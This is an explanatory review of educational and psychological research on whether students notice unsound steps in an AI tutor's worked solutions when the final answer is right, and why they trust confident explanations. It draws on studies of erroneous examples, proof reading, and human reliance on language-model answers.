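Counting decimal places is the correct method for multiplication, so a page of multiplication exercises would have confirmed it every time. Benny also used it for addition, where it doesn't work. His method for converting fractions to decimals gave 1.5 for both 4/11 and 11/4. When Erlwanger pointed this out, Benny saw nothing wrong with it.

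Erlwanger's interviews show why the answer key didn't correct Benny. It listed one answer per question, so when Benny wrote 2/4 where it had 1/2, the aide marked him wrong. Benny knew the two were equal, and concluded that his other rejected answers were also right, in a different form from the one in the key. If he scored below 80%, he looked for the pattern in the correct answers and changed his own to match. He agreed, with some feeling, that finding answers was like a game, and called it "a wild goose chase".

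Erlwanger visited twice a week for eight weeks and spent part of that time on remedial teaching. When he interviewed Benny again five weeks later, Benny correctly wrote 29/10 as 2.9. But he still gave 0.07 for 0.3 + 0.4, and he gave 0.7 for the same sum written as 3/10 + 4/10. He thought both answers were right because one problem had decimals and the other didn't. A tape measure did begin to trouble him, though. His height was 157.5 cm and his friend's was 145.5 cm, and he knew that together they came to 303 cm, while his rule gave 30.30.

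Benny's case shows that a pupil can pass test after test with right answers reached by wrong rules, and can keep using those rules after several weeks of patient teaching. It isn't evidence about faulty solutions, because the programme's materials were correct. It is also the case of only one boy, and Erlwanger began with him largely because he was willing to talk. Benny worked on paper, but Penn State World Campus, which sets Erlwanger's study as course reading, notes that many computer programs for independent learning now follow a similar model.

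In *Examining Productive Failure, Productive Success, Unproductive Failure, and Unproductive Success in Learning*, Kapur (2016) calls teaching with this result *unproductive success*, meaning good performance in the short term without matching learning in the long term. In one example he takes from research, children who had learned words from dictionary definitions could state what "correlate" meant, but one of them used it in the sentence "Me and my parents correlate". Kapur is writing about drill and rote learning and doesn't discuss false rules. But a pupil who has learned to borrow from the leftmost digit will get full marks on a page of two-digit subtractions, and both she and her teacher will take that as a sign of understanding.

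Kapur also describes the reverse, *productive failure*. Students first try problems that need an idea they haven't met, and usually fail. A teacher then builds on their attempts to teach the idea. Kapur argues that students can learn more this way than if the teacher had explained the idea first. Their wrong attempts are useful because the lesson afterwards deals with them.

### Experiments in which mistakes helped

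Several experiments have found that students learn more when some of the solutions they study are wrong. In *Microgenetic Studies of Self-Explanation* (2002), Robert Siegler reported on primary-school children who worked on problems such as 3 + 4 + 5 = __ + 5. A common wrong answer is 12, which a child gets by adding the numbers before the equals sign. Children who were asked to explain both why a correct answer was correct and why a wrong answer was wrong learned more than those asked to explain only the correct answer.

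Kelley Durkin and Bethany Rittle-Johnson found something similar with decimals in *The Effectiveness of Using Incorrect Examples to Support Learning about Decimal Magnitude* (2012). Their 74 fourth- and fifth-graders compared either two correct examples or a correct one with an incorrect one. The children who saw incorrect examples learned more about the concepts and procedures and had fewer misconceptions afterwards. Those who knew little at the start benefited as much as the rest.

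In *Using Example Problems to Improve Student Learning in Algebra* (2013), Julie Booth and colleagues added examples to the Algebra I Cognitive Tutor, an intelligent tutoring system. They told students which examples were wrong and asked students to explain them. In the first of two classroom experiments, students who explained examples understood the concepts better than students who only practised. The second experiment compared types of example. Incorrect examples, alone or mixed with correct ones, seemed to improve conceptual understanding the most.

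The largest of these studies used erroneous examples in a web-based tutor. Deanne Adams, Bruce McLaren and colleagues first tried this approach in 2014 with 208 middle-school students learning decimals, and McLaren, Adams and Richard Mayer repeated it with 390 students in *Delayed Learning Effects with Erroneous Examples* (2015). One group had to find, explain and fix errors in solutions, while the other solved the same problems and explained their own answers. Both groups got feedback.

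The two groups did equally well on a test straight afterwards. A week later, the students who had worked on faulty solutions scored higher. In the larger study the gain was a modest third of a standard deviation or so, enough to move an average student from the 50th percentile to about the 63rd. These students had also enjoyed the lessons less. The comparison group solved problems and didn't study correct examples, so these two studies can't show that faulty examples are better than sound ones.

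*Finding and Fixing Errors in Worked Examples* (2007), by Cornelia Große and Alexander Renkl, compared two groups of university students learning probability. One group saw only correct solutions. The other saw a mixture of correct and incorrect ones, with the errors either highlighted or left for students to find. The mixture helped students who already knew something about the topic to solve new kinds of problem, but students who knew little did better with correct solutions only. Highlighting the errors helped students who knew little but made no difference to those who knew more, who could presumably find the errors on their own.

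Große and Renkl also looked at what students wrote while they studied. Incorrect solutions prompted some useful new kinds of explanation, but students gave far fewer explanations based on the principles of probability. A student working out what went wrong has less attention left for why the right method works.

Differences in how much help beginners had may explain the conflict with Durkin and Rittle-Johnson. In their study, children learning decimals could see a correct example beside the wrong one, and the errors were common ones in a fairly simple topic. Probability problems are harder, and a student who can't find the error can't learn from it.

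In all of these experiments, students knew that there was a mistake, or were asked to find or explain one. Siegler's children could learn that adding everything before the equals sign is wrong, and why, because someone had told them that 12 was a wrong answer. If nobody had, the 12 would have been an example of how to do the problem. A teacher can use a chatbot's faulty solution as an exercise in the same way, if she tells students that it contains a mistake. The experiments give no reason to expect that a student will benefit from a mistake she believes is correct.

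### Mistakes that nobody points out

The closest experiments on unannounced mistakes come from research on memory for facts. In *Learning Facts from Fiction* (2003), Elizabeth Marsh, Michelle Meade and Henry Roediger had people read short stories in which characters made passing claims about the world, some of them false. A character might say that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia. In a general-knowledge test afterwards, people who had read a false claim were more likely to give it as their answer. They also learned true claims from the stories, and they often believed they had known the information, true or false, before the experiment.

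That last finding is a particular worry for teaching. When a student learns that a source was unreliable, she can reconsider the rules she remembers learning from it, but she has no reason to reconsider a rule she thinks she has always known.

In *Learning Errors from Fiction* (2006), Marsh and Lisa Fazio gave some readers a general warning that the stories contained errors, but these readers relied on the stories as much as everyone else. Easier stories, which should have left readers more attention to spare, made no difference either. Readers relied on the stories less only when they had to press a key each time they noticed an error, and even then some of the effect remained. Most readers could check what they read, at least to some extent, but they didn't do it unless the task kept reminding them.

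Warning people about a specific error works better than warning them that there may be errors. In *Using Popular Films to Enhance Classroom Learning* (2009), Andrew Butler and colleagues had people read accurate history texts and watch clips from films on the same subjects. Some clips contradicted the text. A week later, when asked about the text, people often answered with the film's version. Telling them beforehand exactly what the film got wrong greatly reduced this, while a general warning that films can be inaccurate did not. Someone has to know where the error is to give the specific warning.

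An error can also be corrected afterwards. In *The Hypercorrection Effect Persists over a Week, but High-Confidence Errors Return* (2011), Butler, Fazio and Marsh asked people science questions, had them rate their confidence, and then gave them the right answers. People were more likely to correct an error if they had been confident of it, probably because the surprise made them pay attention. But they corrected fewer errors on a test a week later than on an immediate test. When they still got a question wrong after a week, they were more likely to repeat their original answer if they had been sure of it.

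### From facts to procedures

These studies only partly support the worry about AI tutors. None of the experiments gave beginners solutions with correct answers and an unsound step, without warning them about it, and then tested them on problems where that step fails. The size of the harm is therefore unknown, and there are reasons to expect either more or less of it than the research on fiction suggests.

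The effect could be larger because a beginner knows so little that she can check what she reads against. Marsh's readers picked up false statements even about fairly well-known facts, although they knew they were reading fiction. A student who asks a tutor how to borrow in subtraction doesn't yet know how, and is relying on the tutor to teach her. She is also less likely to be corrected. Butler's participants saw the right answer next to their own wrong one, whereas a student who follows unsound working to the right answer sees her answer marked correct.

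A student uses a procedure again and again, so a false one will eventually fail. Reading that St Petersburg is the capital of Russia leads to no such test. The textbooks in VanLehn's study went on to three-digit subtraction, where correct examples show pupils that they should borrow from the next digit, not the leftmost. He found far fewer stable bugs among fifth-graders than third-graders, which suggests that most pupils lose them. However, he tested different children in each grade, and 13% of the older ones still had a bug. Textbooks also present lessons in a fixed order, while a student who decides what to ask a chatbot may not see the example that would correct her for a long time.

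If students generalise across examples, a bad step in one solution should do less damage than the same step repeated every time the topic comes up, because the many good solutions they see will contradict it.

The kind of mistake also matters. Striking out matching digits is easy to remember and easy to apply to the next fraction, so a student could turn it into a rule. When a tutor drops a sign and then adds 5 and −6 to get 11, a student may well copy the dropped sign, but the addition error offers no obvious general rule to learn.

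## Can students spot a faulty step when the answer is right?

A mistake in a tutor's working does little harm to a student who notices it, but beginners tend to be short of the knowledge, the reasons to check and the spare attention they need to notice one. To see that the tutor dropped a sign in the bracket problem, 5 − 2(x − 3) = 1, a student must know that −2 times −3 is +6. She also needs a reason to redo a product the tutor has already worked out, and enough attention to spare while she follows the solution.

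Students most often recheck the steps because the answer is wrong. If the dropped sign were the tutor's only mistake, the tutor would get x = −1. A student who puts −1 back into the equation gets 13 on the left instead of 1, so she knows there is a mistake and can look for it. But if a second mistake brings the tutor to the correct answer, x = 5, the check works and she moves on. She might still notice the faulty step if she had tried the problem first and got a different second line.

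### Reading past a contradiction

*Comprehension monitoring* means keeping track of whether you understand what you are reading. Markman (1979), in *Realizing That You Don't Understand*, tested it by giving primary-school children short essays that contradicted themselves. One said there is no light at the bottom of the ocean, and also that some fish there recognise their food by its colour. Even 12-year-olds said many of these essays made sense. They could recall the sentences when asked and draw the necessary inferences, and they were generally willing to question the experimenter.

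In later experiments, Markman had children repeat the two conflicting sentences, or warned them that an essay had a problem. She concluded that to notice a contradiction, a child has to hold both statements in mind and compare them, which children of this age can do but don't do spontaneously. Much younger children can catch a contradiction if it is plain enough. *Even a four-year-old can tell when you're contradicting yourself* (Jarrett, 2016) describes research in which children that young noticed a speaker's contradiction.

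Adults miss contradictions too, even when they are searching for them. Glenberg, Wilkinson and Epstein (1982), in *The illusion of knowing*, gave 94 psychology students three short texts each and told them to look for contradictions. When a text contained one, it was always between the last two sentences. For example, one sentence reported "frequent fluctuations" in which candidates voters preferred, and the next explained why their opinions were stable. The students also rated how well they had understood each text, from 1 to 4. Glenberg and colleagues counted an illusion of knowing whenever a student missed the contradiction and gave a rating of 3 or 4.

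Students missed the contradiction but felt they had understood the text in only 6% of cases when the text was one paragraph long and the last sentence referred back to the one before ("this stability"). That rose to 51% (24 of 47) when two more paragraphs came first and the last sentence presented the contradiction as a new conclusion ("thus stabilizing political opinions"). In total, students missed 29 of the 47 contradictions in the longer version.

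Glenberg and colleagues suggest that readers check a statement against earlier ones when its wording refers back to them, but simply add it to what they know when its wording marks it as new. If this also applies to mathematics, mistakes in a worked solution are easy to miss, because nearly every line presents something new.

### Feeling sure of an explanation

People also overrate how well they understand explanations. Leonid Rozenblit and Frank Keil (2002) asked people to rate their understanding of how 48 things work, such as zips and can openers, and then to write step-by-step explanations of four of them. *Understanding, fast and shallow* recounts that people rated their understanding lower after trying to explain. Rozenblit and Keil called this overconfidence the *illusion of explanatory depth*. It was greater for mechanisms than for facts, film plots or procedures such as cooking pasta.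 By analogy, a student may judge fairly well whether she can carry out a method, but much less well whether she knows why it works. For example, she can easily strike out the sixes in 16/64 to get 1/4 without realising that the step is invalid.

*Illusions of Understanding in the Sciences* suggests that this illusion will grow as AI answers become easier to get, because people tend to believe they know what they can easily look up.

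A false explanation can leave a student feeling just as confident as a true one. In *Misconceptions in Physics Explainer Videos and the Illusion of Understanding*, Kulgemeyer and Wittwer (2022) randomly assigned 149 trainee primary teachers to watch one of two videos about force. Most of the trainees had taken no physics in their last three years of school. The videos, each about two minutes long, used the same narrator, pictures and examples, but one was correct and the other taught the common misconception that a moving object has force stored in it and stops when the force runs out. Both explained why a golf ball stops after someone hits it, the correct one by friction and the other by the ball using up its stored force. Since a golf ball does stop, a student could not have rejected the false explanation by checking its prediction.

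The two groups were about equally confident that they had understood, averaging 1.66 after the false video and 1.71 after the correct one on a scale from 1 (most confident) to 5. But the share of answers that fitted the misconception rose from 34% to 65% in the group that saw the false video, and only from 33% to 35% in the other group.

This study resembles learning from an AI tutor's unsound working more than the research on errors in fiction does, because the students were trying to learn a principle and nobody had warned them that it might be wrong. But the false idea ran through the whole video rather than a single step, and the students took the test straight afterwards, on situations close to those in the video.

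Knowing more about a subject doesn't necessarily make a student's confidence more reliable. In *Inexpert calibration of comprehension*, Glenberg and Epstein had students of physics and music read texts from both fields. The more expertise students had in a field, the less accurately their confidence about a text in that field predicted how well they answered questions about it. Glenberg and Epstein think the students were rating their expertise in the field rather than their understanding of the text.

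### Judging the proof of a true theorem

The closest research on correct answers with faulty reasoning looks at how students judge proofs. The theorem is usually true, so only the argument is in doubt.

In *Validations of Proofs Considered as Texts*, Selden and Selden (2003) interviewed eight university students, all training to be mathematicians or mathematics teachers, who were a few weeks into a course on writing proofs. Each student first tried to prove the theorem that if n² is a multiple of 3, then n is too, and two succeeded. All eight then read four arguments for the theorem that earlier students had submitted in a test. Only one of the arguments was valid.

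One of the invalid arguments goes straight from n × n = 3x to the conclusion that n is a multiple of 3. The conclusion is true, but the same step would also show that n is a multiple of 4 whenever n² is, which is false for n = 2. The theorem holds for 3 because 3 is prime, and the argument never uses that fact. Another invalid argument starts from n = 3m, which assumes what it is supposed to prove.

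On a first reading, the students made 32 judgements, of which 15 were correct, 8 were wrong and 9 were unsure. Selden and Selden compare this with guessing, which is a little harsh, since 15 of the 23 definite judgements were right. Four of the eight students accepted the argument that assumed its own conclusion, and only two rejected it. One student wrote that this argument was "the easiest for me to understand".

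The students mostly checked notation and calculations and rarely considered the structure of the whole argument. They also relied on whether it seemed to make sense. Selden and Selden point out that this had worked well enough before, because the proofs the students had seen came from teachers and textbooks and could be assumed correct. When asked how they read proofs, the students described careful habits. Several said they would try an example, but few of them did.

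By the end of interviews lasting about an hour, 26 of the 32 judgements (81%) were correct. The interviewer, who also taught the students' course, never said which arguments were valid, but she encouraged the students to keep thinking and asked questions such as where a letter had come from. The students knew enough to find many of the faults once someone gave them a reason to look, but in all six remaining mistakes they accepted an invalid argument.

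In *Expert and Novice Approaches to Reading Mathematical Proofs*, Inglis and Alcock gave the same four arguments and two others to 18 first-year undergraduates and 12 research mathematicians. Three of the six contained clear mistakes, and the mathematicians rejected these every time. The undergraduates accepted them in 28 of 54 judgements, just over half, although their only task was to decide whether the arguments were valid.

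One of the three proofs is meant to show that infinitely many prime numbers leave a remainder of 1 when divided by 4. The conclusion is true, but the proof relies on the false claim that any number leaving a remainder of 1 has a prime factor that also does. The number 21 leaves a remainder of 1, but its prime factors, 3 and 7, both leave 3. A student who thought to try a few numbers could find this counterexample in a minute, but 8 of the 18 undergraduates accepted the proof.

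Inglis and Alcock also recorded where people looked. The two groups took about equally long, but the undergraduates spent 55% of their reading time on formulae, compared with 45% for the mathematicians. The mathematicians also looked back and forth between neighbouring lines more often, which Inglis and Alcock take as a sign that the mathematicians were working out the unstated reason why one line follows from another. A student who checks only the formulae can miss a fault in that reason.

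Students seem to notice a gap more easily than a false step that reads smoothly. In Selden and Selden's study, one of the eight students initially accepted the argument that jumps from n² to n, while four accepted the one that assumed its conclusion. Among Inglis and Alcock's 18 undergraduates, 4 accepted the first argument and 11 accepted the second. A reader who can't get from one line to the next knows she is stuck, so a tutor's unexplained jumps would be easier to notice than its false rules. However, this comparison rests on only two arguments.

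A student can also reject a bad argument without finding what is wrong with it. *How do mathematicians determine if an argument is a valid proof?* (Weber, 2008) describes an earlier study in which 13 mathematics students read a flawed proof. Six rejected it, but only two of them for a good reason. It also describes interviews with 16 highly qualified school teachers, many of whom were ready to accept flawed arguments. A teacher who looks over an AI tutor's working may therefore miss some of the faults that her students miss.

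Even experts disagree about what counts as a fault. Five of Inglis and Alcock's 12 mathematicians accepted the jump from n² to n. In *On mathematicians' different standards when evaluating elementary proofs*, Inglis, Mejia-Ramos and colleagues (2013) asked 109 mathematicians whether a proof in undergraduate calculus was valid and found substantial disagreement. A mathematician who accepts a jump may have filled in the missing reason herself, which a beginner often can't do.

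### Spotting mistakes in AI answers

Studies of AI answers are more encouraging at first. In *Evaluating Engineering Students’ Detection of Hallucinations in Large Language Model Solutions*, Deutsch and Oca (2026) showed 38 engineering students four multiple-choice physics questions, each with an answer and a short justification from GPT-5.1. Two of the answers were wrong. The students accepted a wrong answer in only 6 of 76 judgements (8%). They rejected correct answers more often, in 16 of 76 judgements (21%).

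Deutsch and Oca conclude that engineering students don't reliably detect such errors, but these results are fairly good. The task was also easier than spotting unsound working behind a right answer, because both faulty solutions had wrong final answers. A student who could solve the problem could spot the error without reading the justification. All the students had taken or were taking a course in mechanics or in electricity and magnetism.

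Students who used AI more often did somewhat worse, with a correlation of −0.36. This evidence is weak because it comes from 38 people answering four questions, and it can't show that using AI made them worse. Deutsch and Oca also summarise a less encouraging study of ChatGPT's answers to programming questions, in which participants missed the errors in nearly 40% of cases and often preferred ChatGPT's clear, professional tone to correct answers written by people.

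Merten Dahlkemper, Simon Lahme and Pascal Klein, in *How Do Physics Students Evaluate Artificial Intelligence Responses on Comprehension Questions?* (2023), showed 102 physics students three questions with four answers each. They attributed all the answers to ChatGPT, but had written one of the four for each question themselves. The genuine ChatGPT answers were all wrong, imprecise, incomplete or misleading. On the two easier questions, students rated the researchers' answer as the most accurate. On the hardest, which covered a topic most of them didn't know, they rated one of ChatGPT's answers just as highly. Students rated the accuracy of each answer as a whole, so the ratings don't measure how well they would spot a bad reason for a right conclusion.

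Only one of these studies included right answers with wrong explanations. In *When the robotic Maths tutor is wrong*, Helal, Holthaus and colleagues took a robot called Pepper to an English primary school in 2023. Pepper asked 77 children in Years 3 to 5 questions from the Year 3 mathematics curriculum. The children wrote down their own answer to each question, heard one generated by GPT-3.5, and rated its correctness on a row of five faces. Half of the generated responses contained a mistake. The children recognised 76.5% of the correct responses and 72% of the wrong ones. Those who had solved the problem themselves recognised 81% of the wrong ones.

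These figures for wrong responses leave out a middle category, labeled "PART" in the paper. Of the 29 responses the researchers prepared, 13 were faulty. Eight had a wrong answer and a wrong explanation, four had a right answer with a wrong explanation, and one gave only some of the possible answers. The paper doesn't define "PART", but it probably covers the last two groups, whose five responses would account for almost exactly the number of ratings in the category. The children called the responses in this category wrong only 35% of the time. That rate varied with the children's own answers, according to the counts in the paper's charts.

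| Child's own answer | Called a wholly wrong response wrong | Called a partly right response wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Right | 81% (176 of 217) | 18% (32 of 177) |
| Wrong | 64% (156 of 243) | 59% (71 of 120) |

The children who had solved the problem were the best at rejecting wholly wrong responses but the worst at rejecting partly right ones. Most likely, they compared the robot's answer with their own and, if the two matched, saw no reason to question its explanation. Children with a wrong answer would have seen a mismatch and called the robot wrong, often without finding the real fault.

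Some children may have noticed a bad explanation and still marked the response as correct, because the question asked about the robot's "answer". The study therefore can't show how many would have found the fault if asked to check the explanation. But it does show that a child's judgment of an answer can reveal very little about the reasoning behind that answer.

### What makes the difference

The studies that found students good at spotting errors mostly showed them work with wrong final answers. The table compares how often people accepted faulty work. Children who were undecided about a response count as not accepting it.

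| Faulty work | Final result | Who judged it | Accepted it |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.1's solutions (Deutsch and Oca) | Wrong | Engineering students | 8% |
| The robot's wholly wrong responses (Helal and colleagues) | Wrong | Children | 15% |
| The robot's partly right responses (Helal and colleagues) | Probably right in most cases | Children | 44% |
| Proofs with clear mistakes (Inglis and Alcock) | True theorem | First-year undergraduates | 52% |
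| The same proofs (Inglis and Alcock) | True theorem | Mathematicians | 0% |

The tasks differ too much for the percentages to measure the effect of a right answer precisely. For example, university proofs are harder than Year 3 arithmetic. But in the robot study, the same children judged both kinds of response and accepted about three times as many of the partly right ones.

Mathematicians rejected every clearly flawed proof, so a reader who knows enough can find a bad argument even when its conclusion is true. Students who use a tutor often know too little to do this. The children who caught 81% of the robot's wrong answers could already do the problem, whereas a student usually asks for a solution because she can't. Dahlkemper and colleagues' physics students also could no longer pick out the best answer when they reached a topic they didn't know.

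Even the more pessimistic results may overstate how often a student would notice a fault while using a tutor, because the researchers asked people to judge what they read. Inglis and Alcock note that someone reading a proof to understand it starts by assuming it is valid. A student may also trust the tutor too much to check. In a study by Li and colleagues, students learning from a chatbot reported only about 15% of its errors.

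## Why do students believe a confident source over their own doubts?

No student can check most of what they learn at school. Pupils have to take somebody's word that an atom has a nucleus, and they learn to divide fractions long before they could prove that the method works. Deferring to a source that is usually right is reasonable, and a student who refused to would learn very little.

*Epistemic Vigilance* (Sperber, Clément et al., 2010) argues that we usually benefit from relying on other people, because they know things we don't and are wrong about as often as we are. Because they may also be mistaken or want to mislead us, the paper argues, we have *epistemic vigilance*, a set of mental mechanisms for judging whether to believe what others tell us. It compares this to walking down a busy street, where we trust strangers not to bump into us but still watch where they are going.

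People can be vigilant about the source, asking whether the speaker is competent and honest, or about the content, asking whether the claim fits what they already believe. Students should be vigilant about the content of a worked solution, since someone who presents a logical argument normally wants the listener to accept the conclusion because it follows from the premises, not just because the speaker said it. A student who accepts that −2(x − 3) is −2x − 6 because the tutor wrote it is trusting the tutor on something she could have worked out herself.

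A student may believe a tutor's line even if it looks odd to her. Sperber and colleagues describe what happens when a claim clashes with a listener's own belief. If you guess that Gil is in his early twenties and he tells you he is 29, you simply correct your guess, because he is an authority on his age and you weren't sure. If you are confident in both your belief and the source, you have to decide which to give up. A student who half remembers that two negatives make a positive, and then sees the tutor write −6, is much like the person guessing Gil's age. She will probably conclude that she misremembered. This habit usually serves her well, because when a beginner disagrees with a good tutor, the beginner is usually wrong.

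Some psychologists have argued that people automatically believe whatever they hear and reject it only afterwards. In an experiment by Daniel Gilbert and colleagues, people read statements such as "A Monishna is a star", supposedly about words in the Hopi language, and then saw whether each was true or false. If they were distracted while seeing this, they tended to remember false statements as true. Sperber and colleagues object that the participants had no reason to care what a Monishna was. When other researchers used statements with consequences, such as "Patrick is a good father", the effect disappeared. So students don't believe everything they're told, but they may not check a step if nothing seems to depend on it. A student who wants to finish her homework has little reason to check the steps once the answer is right.

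### How a source earns trust

Even preschool children keep track of who has been right. *Preschoolers mistrust ignorant and inaccurate speakers* (Koenig and Harris, 2005) reports three experiments with 119 children. In the first, a previously accurate person and a previously inaccurate one gave different names for an unfamiliar object. Four-year-olds asked the accurate person for information and believed her, but three-year-olds did not do so reliably. Corriveau (2012) describes research in which three- and four-year-olds at first trusted an adult more than a child, but switched when the adult made mistakes and the child didn't.

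Children treat machines in a similar way. In *A Human-like Mind Improves Preschoolers Trust in Robots* (Brink and Wellman, 2018), 102 three-year-olds learned the names of new objects from pairs of devices, and they trusted an accurate robot over an inaccurate one. This preference was stronger in children who thought the devices had minds. Believing that a device has a mind seems to matter less by age five. In *Children Selectively Trust Informative Gestures from Non-Agentic Robots* (Goldman, Poulin-Dubois and Baumann, 2026), five-year-olds followed an accurate robot even when it showed few signs of acting on its own.

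In *School-age children are more skeptical of inaccurate robots than adults*, Flanagan, Georgiou and colleagues (2024) measured how trust rises and falls. They had 168 children aged four to seven play a word game with either a robot or a woman on video. On each of eight turns, the partner suggested one of three made-up names for a strange object, the child chose a name, and the screen showed who was right. The partner was right on the first four turns and wrong on the last four.

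About 61% of the children followed the partner's first suggestion, before they knew its record, although only a third would have chosen that name by guessing. After two right answers, their trust rose further, by about the same amount for the robot and the woman. After the partner's first wrong answer, between 57% and 68% of each group still followed its next suggestion. After its second wrong answer, they followed its suggestions no more often than chance. The older children were more sceptical than the younger ones throughout.

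The children could stop trusting their partner because the screen showed them when the partner was wrong. When a tutor reaches the correct answer, x = 5, by unsound steps, the student sees a tick instead, which looks like one more reason to trust the tutor.

### From right answers to trusted working

A student might come to trust an AI tutor's reasoning because its final answers keep matching the answer key. She then looks less closely at the steps and may eventually learn one that is false.

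There is direct evidence that right answers build trust, though most of it comes from young children learning words. Some evidence also suggests that trust spreads from one kind of information to another. According to Corriveau, children who have heard people name objects accurately or inaccurately also prefer the accurate person when they want to know what an object is for. But these experiments only tested trust in facts, such as an object's name or purpose, so it is an inference that people who give right answers also gain trust for their reasons.

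Even young children don't judge a source only by whether its answers are right. In *When Being Right Is Not Enough*, four- and five-year-olds met two people who had both been right, one unaided and one who had always relied on help. The children were more likely to ask the unaided person for new information. In *How children revise their beliefs in light of reasons*, Schleihauf, Herrmann and colleagues found that children of this age can also tell good reasons from bad ones. But the children in the first study had seen the help being given. If a developer puts an answer key in an AI tutor's hidden instructions, the student has no way of knowing that the tutor needed one.

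The last part of the argument is that a student who accepts the answer looks less closely at the steps. In Helal and colleagues' robot study, children who had solved a problem correctly rarely objected to a partly right response, which fits this pattern. A larger study, *Critical or Compliant?* (Park, Deng and colleagues, 2025), showed each of 800 adults one picture and story, a model's verdict on whether the behaviour was morally acceptable, and the model's reasoning. In some cases the researchers had removed a vital step from the reasoning, added a contradiction or invented a detail.

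People reported an error in 69% of the cases with a contradiction and 66% of those with an invented detail, but in only 39% of those with a missing step. They also reported errors in 15.5% of the sound explanations, so some of the errors they caught were probably lucky guesses. Average agreement with the verdict was 4.0 on a seven-point scale when a step was missing, barely below the 4.2 for sound reasoning. Gaps were the hardest flaws to notice here, whereas the two proofs compared earlier suggested that students notice gaps more easily than false steps. Perhaps readers can use common sense to fill a gap in a story about everyday behaviour, but not in a proof.

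The more people agreed with the verdict, the less likely they were to report an error (correlation −0.29). Park and colleagues take this as a sign that people who like a conclusion don't examine the reasoning, but participants answered the question about errors first, so some may instead have agreed less because they had found one. The study also averages over right and wrong verdicts, and moral questions have no answer key. Nobody seems to have run the decisive experiment, which would give some students a tutor whose past answers were all correct and others a tutor whose past answers were sometimes wrong, then show both groups the same faulty step.

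A record of right answers is weak evidence that a tutor's working is sound. Suppose a student thinks her tutor is equally likely to be good or poor. A good tutor always gives the right answer with sound working. A poor tutor gives the right answer to 97% of problems but sound working for only 80%. The poor tutor has a 54% chance of getting 20 answers right in a row (0.97²⁰), so after 20 right answers the student should be only 65% sure that she has the good one. If she is able to check the working, she would learn more from checking just five solutions: finding sound working in all five would make her 75% sure, because the poor tutor has only a 33% chance of producing that (0.8⁵).

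### What makes an explanation convincing

Irrelevant scientific detail can make an explanation more convincing without making it more sound. In *The Seductive Allure of Neuroscience Explanations* (2008), Deena Weisberg and colleagues gave people good and bad explanations of psychological findings, some of which included logically irrelevant neuroscience. Non-experts found explanations more satisfying when they included it, especially the bad ones. The added neuroscience didn't mislead experts. A tutor that writes "by the distributive law" next to a wrongly expanded bracket might gain credibility in the same way, although the study didn't test mathematics.

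Repetition is another reason. People tend to rate a statement as truer if they have seen it before, probably because familiar statements are easier to take in and people mistake that ease for truth. In *Knowledge Does Not Protect Against Illusory Truth* (2015), Lisa Fazio and colleagues found that this happens even with statements that contradict what people know, such as the claim that a sari is the pleated skirt worn by Scots. If a tutor says in every subtraction problem that you borrow from the leftmost digit, the rule may begin to sound right even to a pupil who once learned the correct one.

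People also find longer explanations more convincing. In *What Large Language Models Know and What People Think They Know*, Steyvers, Tejeda and colleagues (2024) showed 301 American adults questions from school and professional exams and trivia quizzes, along with a language model's answers and explanations, and asked how likely each answer was to be right. In one experiment, the explanation was long, short, or only a sentence such as "I am somewhat sure that the answer is [A]". For one of the models, the long explanations had a median of 115 words and the short ones 34.

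In the study, people were more confident in answers with longer explanations, but no better at telling which answers were right. They rated a right answer above a wrong one 54% of the time with long explanations and 57% with no explanation, where chance is 50%. The models' internal probabilities ranked the right answer higher about 75% to 78% of the time, so these probabilities contained information about reliability that the explanations left out. People were better at telling right answers from wrong ones when the wording reflected the probabilities.

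In Park and colleagues' study, confident phrases such as "without doubt" made people less likely to notice errors but didn't change how much they said they trusted the model. A school that surveyed its students about trust would miss this effect.

In *Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models*, Kim, Vaughan and colleagues (2025) separated the effect of explanations from the effect of sources. They asked 308 American adults eight difficult yes-or-no questions each, such as whether more than two thirds of South America's population live in Brazil. Each question came with a reply from a fictional model called Theta, which was right half the time. The table shows how often people gave the same answer as Theta.

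| What Theta's reply contained | Agreed when Theta was right | Agreed when Theta was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Answer only | 67% | 78% |
| Answer and explanation | 78% | 83% |
| Answer and sources | 73% | 68% |
| Answer, explanation and sources | 80% | 77% |

In the top row, people agreed more often with wrong answers than with right ones because the researchers chose questions that most people get wrong. Explanations raised agreement in both columns. Sources raised agreement when Theta was right and lowered it when Theta was wrong, even though 189 of the 308 people never clicked on one.

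When Theta gave no sources, people rated its justifications for wrong answers as highly as those for right ones, at 5.5 out of 7. Explanations also made people less curious. When people saw only a right answer, 71% had a follow-up question they wanted to ask, compared with 28% when they also saw an explanation. In a tutoring session, follow-up questions are one of the main ways to uncover a faulty step.

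Three of the twelve explanations for wrong answers contradicted themselves. One included the claim that more than two thirds of South Americans live in Brazil, alongside population figures of 213 million out of 430 million, which is about half. People agreed with wrong answers 70% of the time when the explanation contradicted itself and 83% of the time when it was consistent. Kim and colleagues see this as a sign that inconsistencies help people notice errors. The effect is modest, though, since people still usually accepted answers that the explanations had disproved. With only three such explanations, the questions themselves may also account for some of the difference.

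### Automation bias

*Automation bias*, the tendency to follow an automated system instead of one's own checking or judgment, also makes students more likely to believe an AI tutor. Researchers first studied it among pilots, who sometimes acted on a wrong alert despite what their other instruments showed, or missed a problem because no alert had sounded. A student makes the first kind of mistake when she crosses out her own correct +6 because the tutor has −6, and the second when she skips a check because the tutor hasn't flagged anything. *From Trust to Appropriate Reliance* (2026) links this kind of over-reliance to a belief that the system is superior. A student has more reason than a pilot to believe this, because the tutor usually is better at the subject than she is.

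### When people check, and when they trust too little

Explanations don't always make over-reliance worse. *Do Reasoning Representations Help Humans Evaluate LLM Outputs?* (2026) cites a 2023 study by Vasconcelos and colleagues, which found that people check an AI's answer only when the effort is low enough. *Overreliance in Writing Tasks* (2026) describes research in which explanations stopped people from blindly accepting wrong suggestions, but only when the explanations made checking easier or more worthwhile than trusting. A tutor's working can make checking easier if it includes a rule, such as striking out matching digits, that the student can quickly try on another fraction, which she can't do if the tutor jumps straight to the answer.

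*Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) tested explanations on high-school graduates, who have roughly the knowledge of a student, with 25 participants for each type of explanation. Each participant judged a model's answers to eight problems from a very hard Indian engineering entrance exam, half of which the model had got wrong, and earned a bonus for every correct judgment. When participants saw only the answer, they accepted about 61% of the right answers and about 53% of the wrong ones (calculated from the paper's figures). When they saw an explanation defending the answer, they accepted 75% of the right answers and about 58% of the wrong ones. When they saw arguments for and against the answer, they accepted 68% of the right answers and about 47% of the wrong ones.

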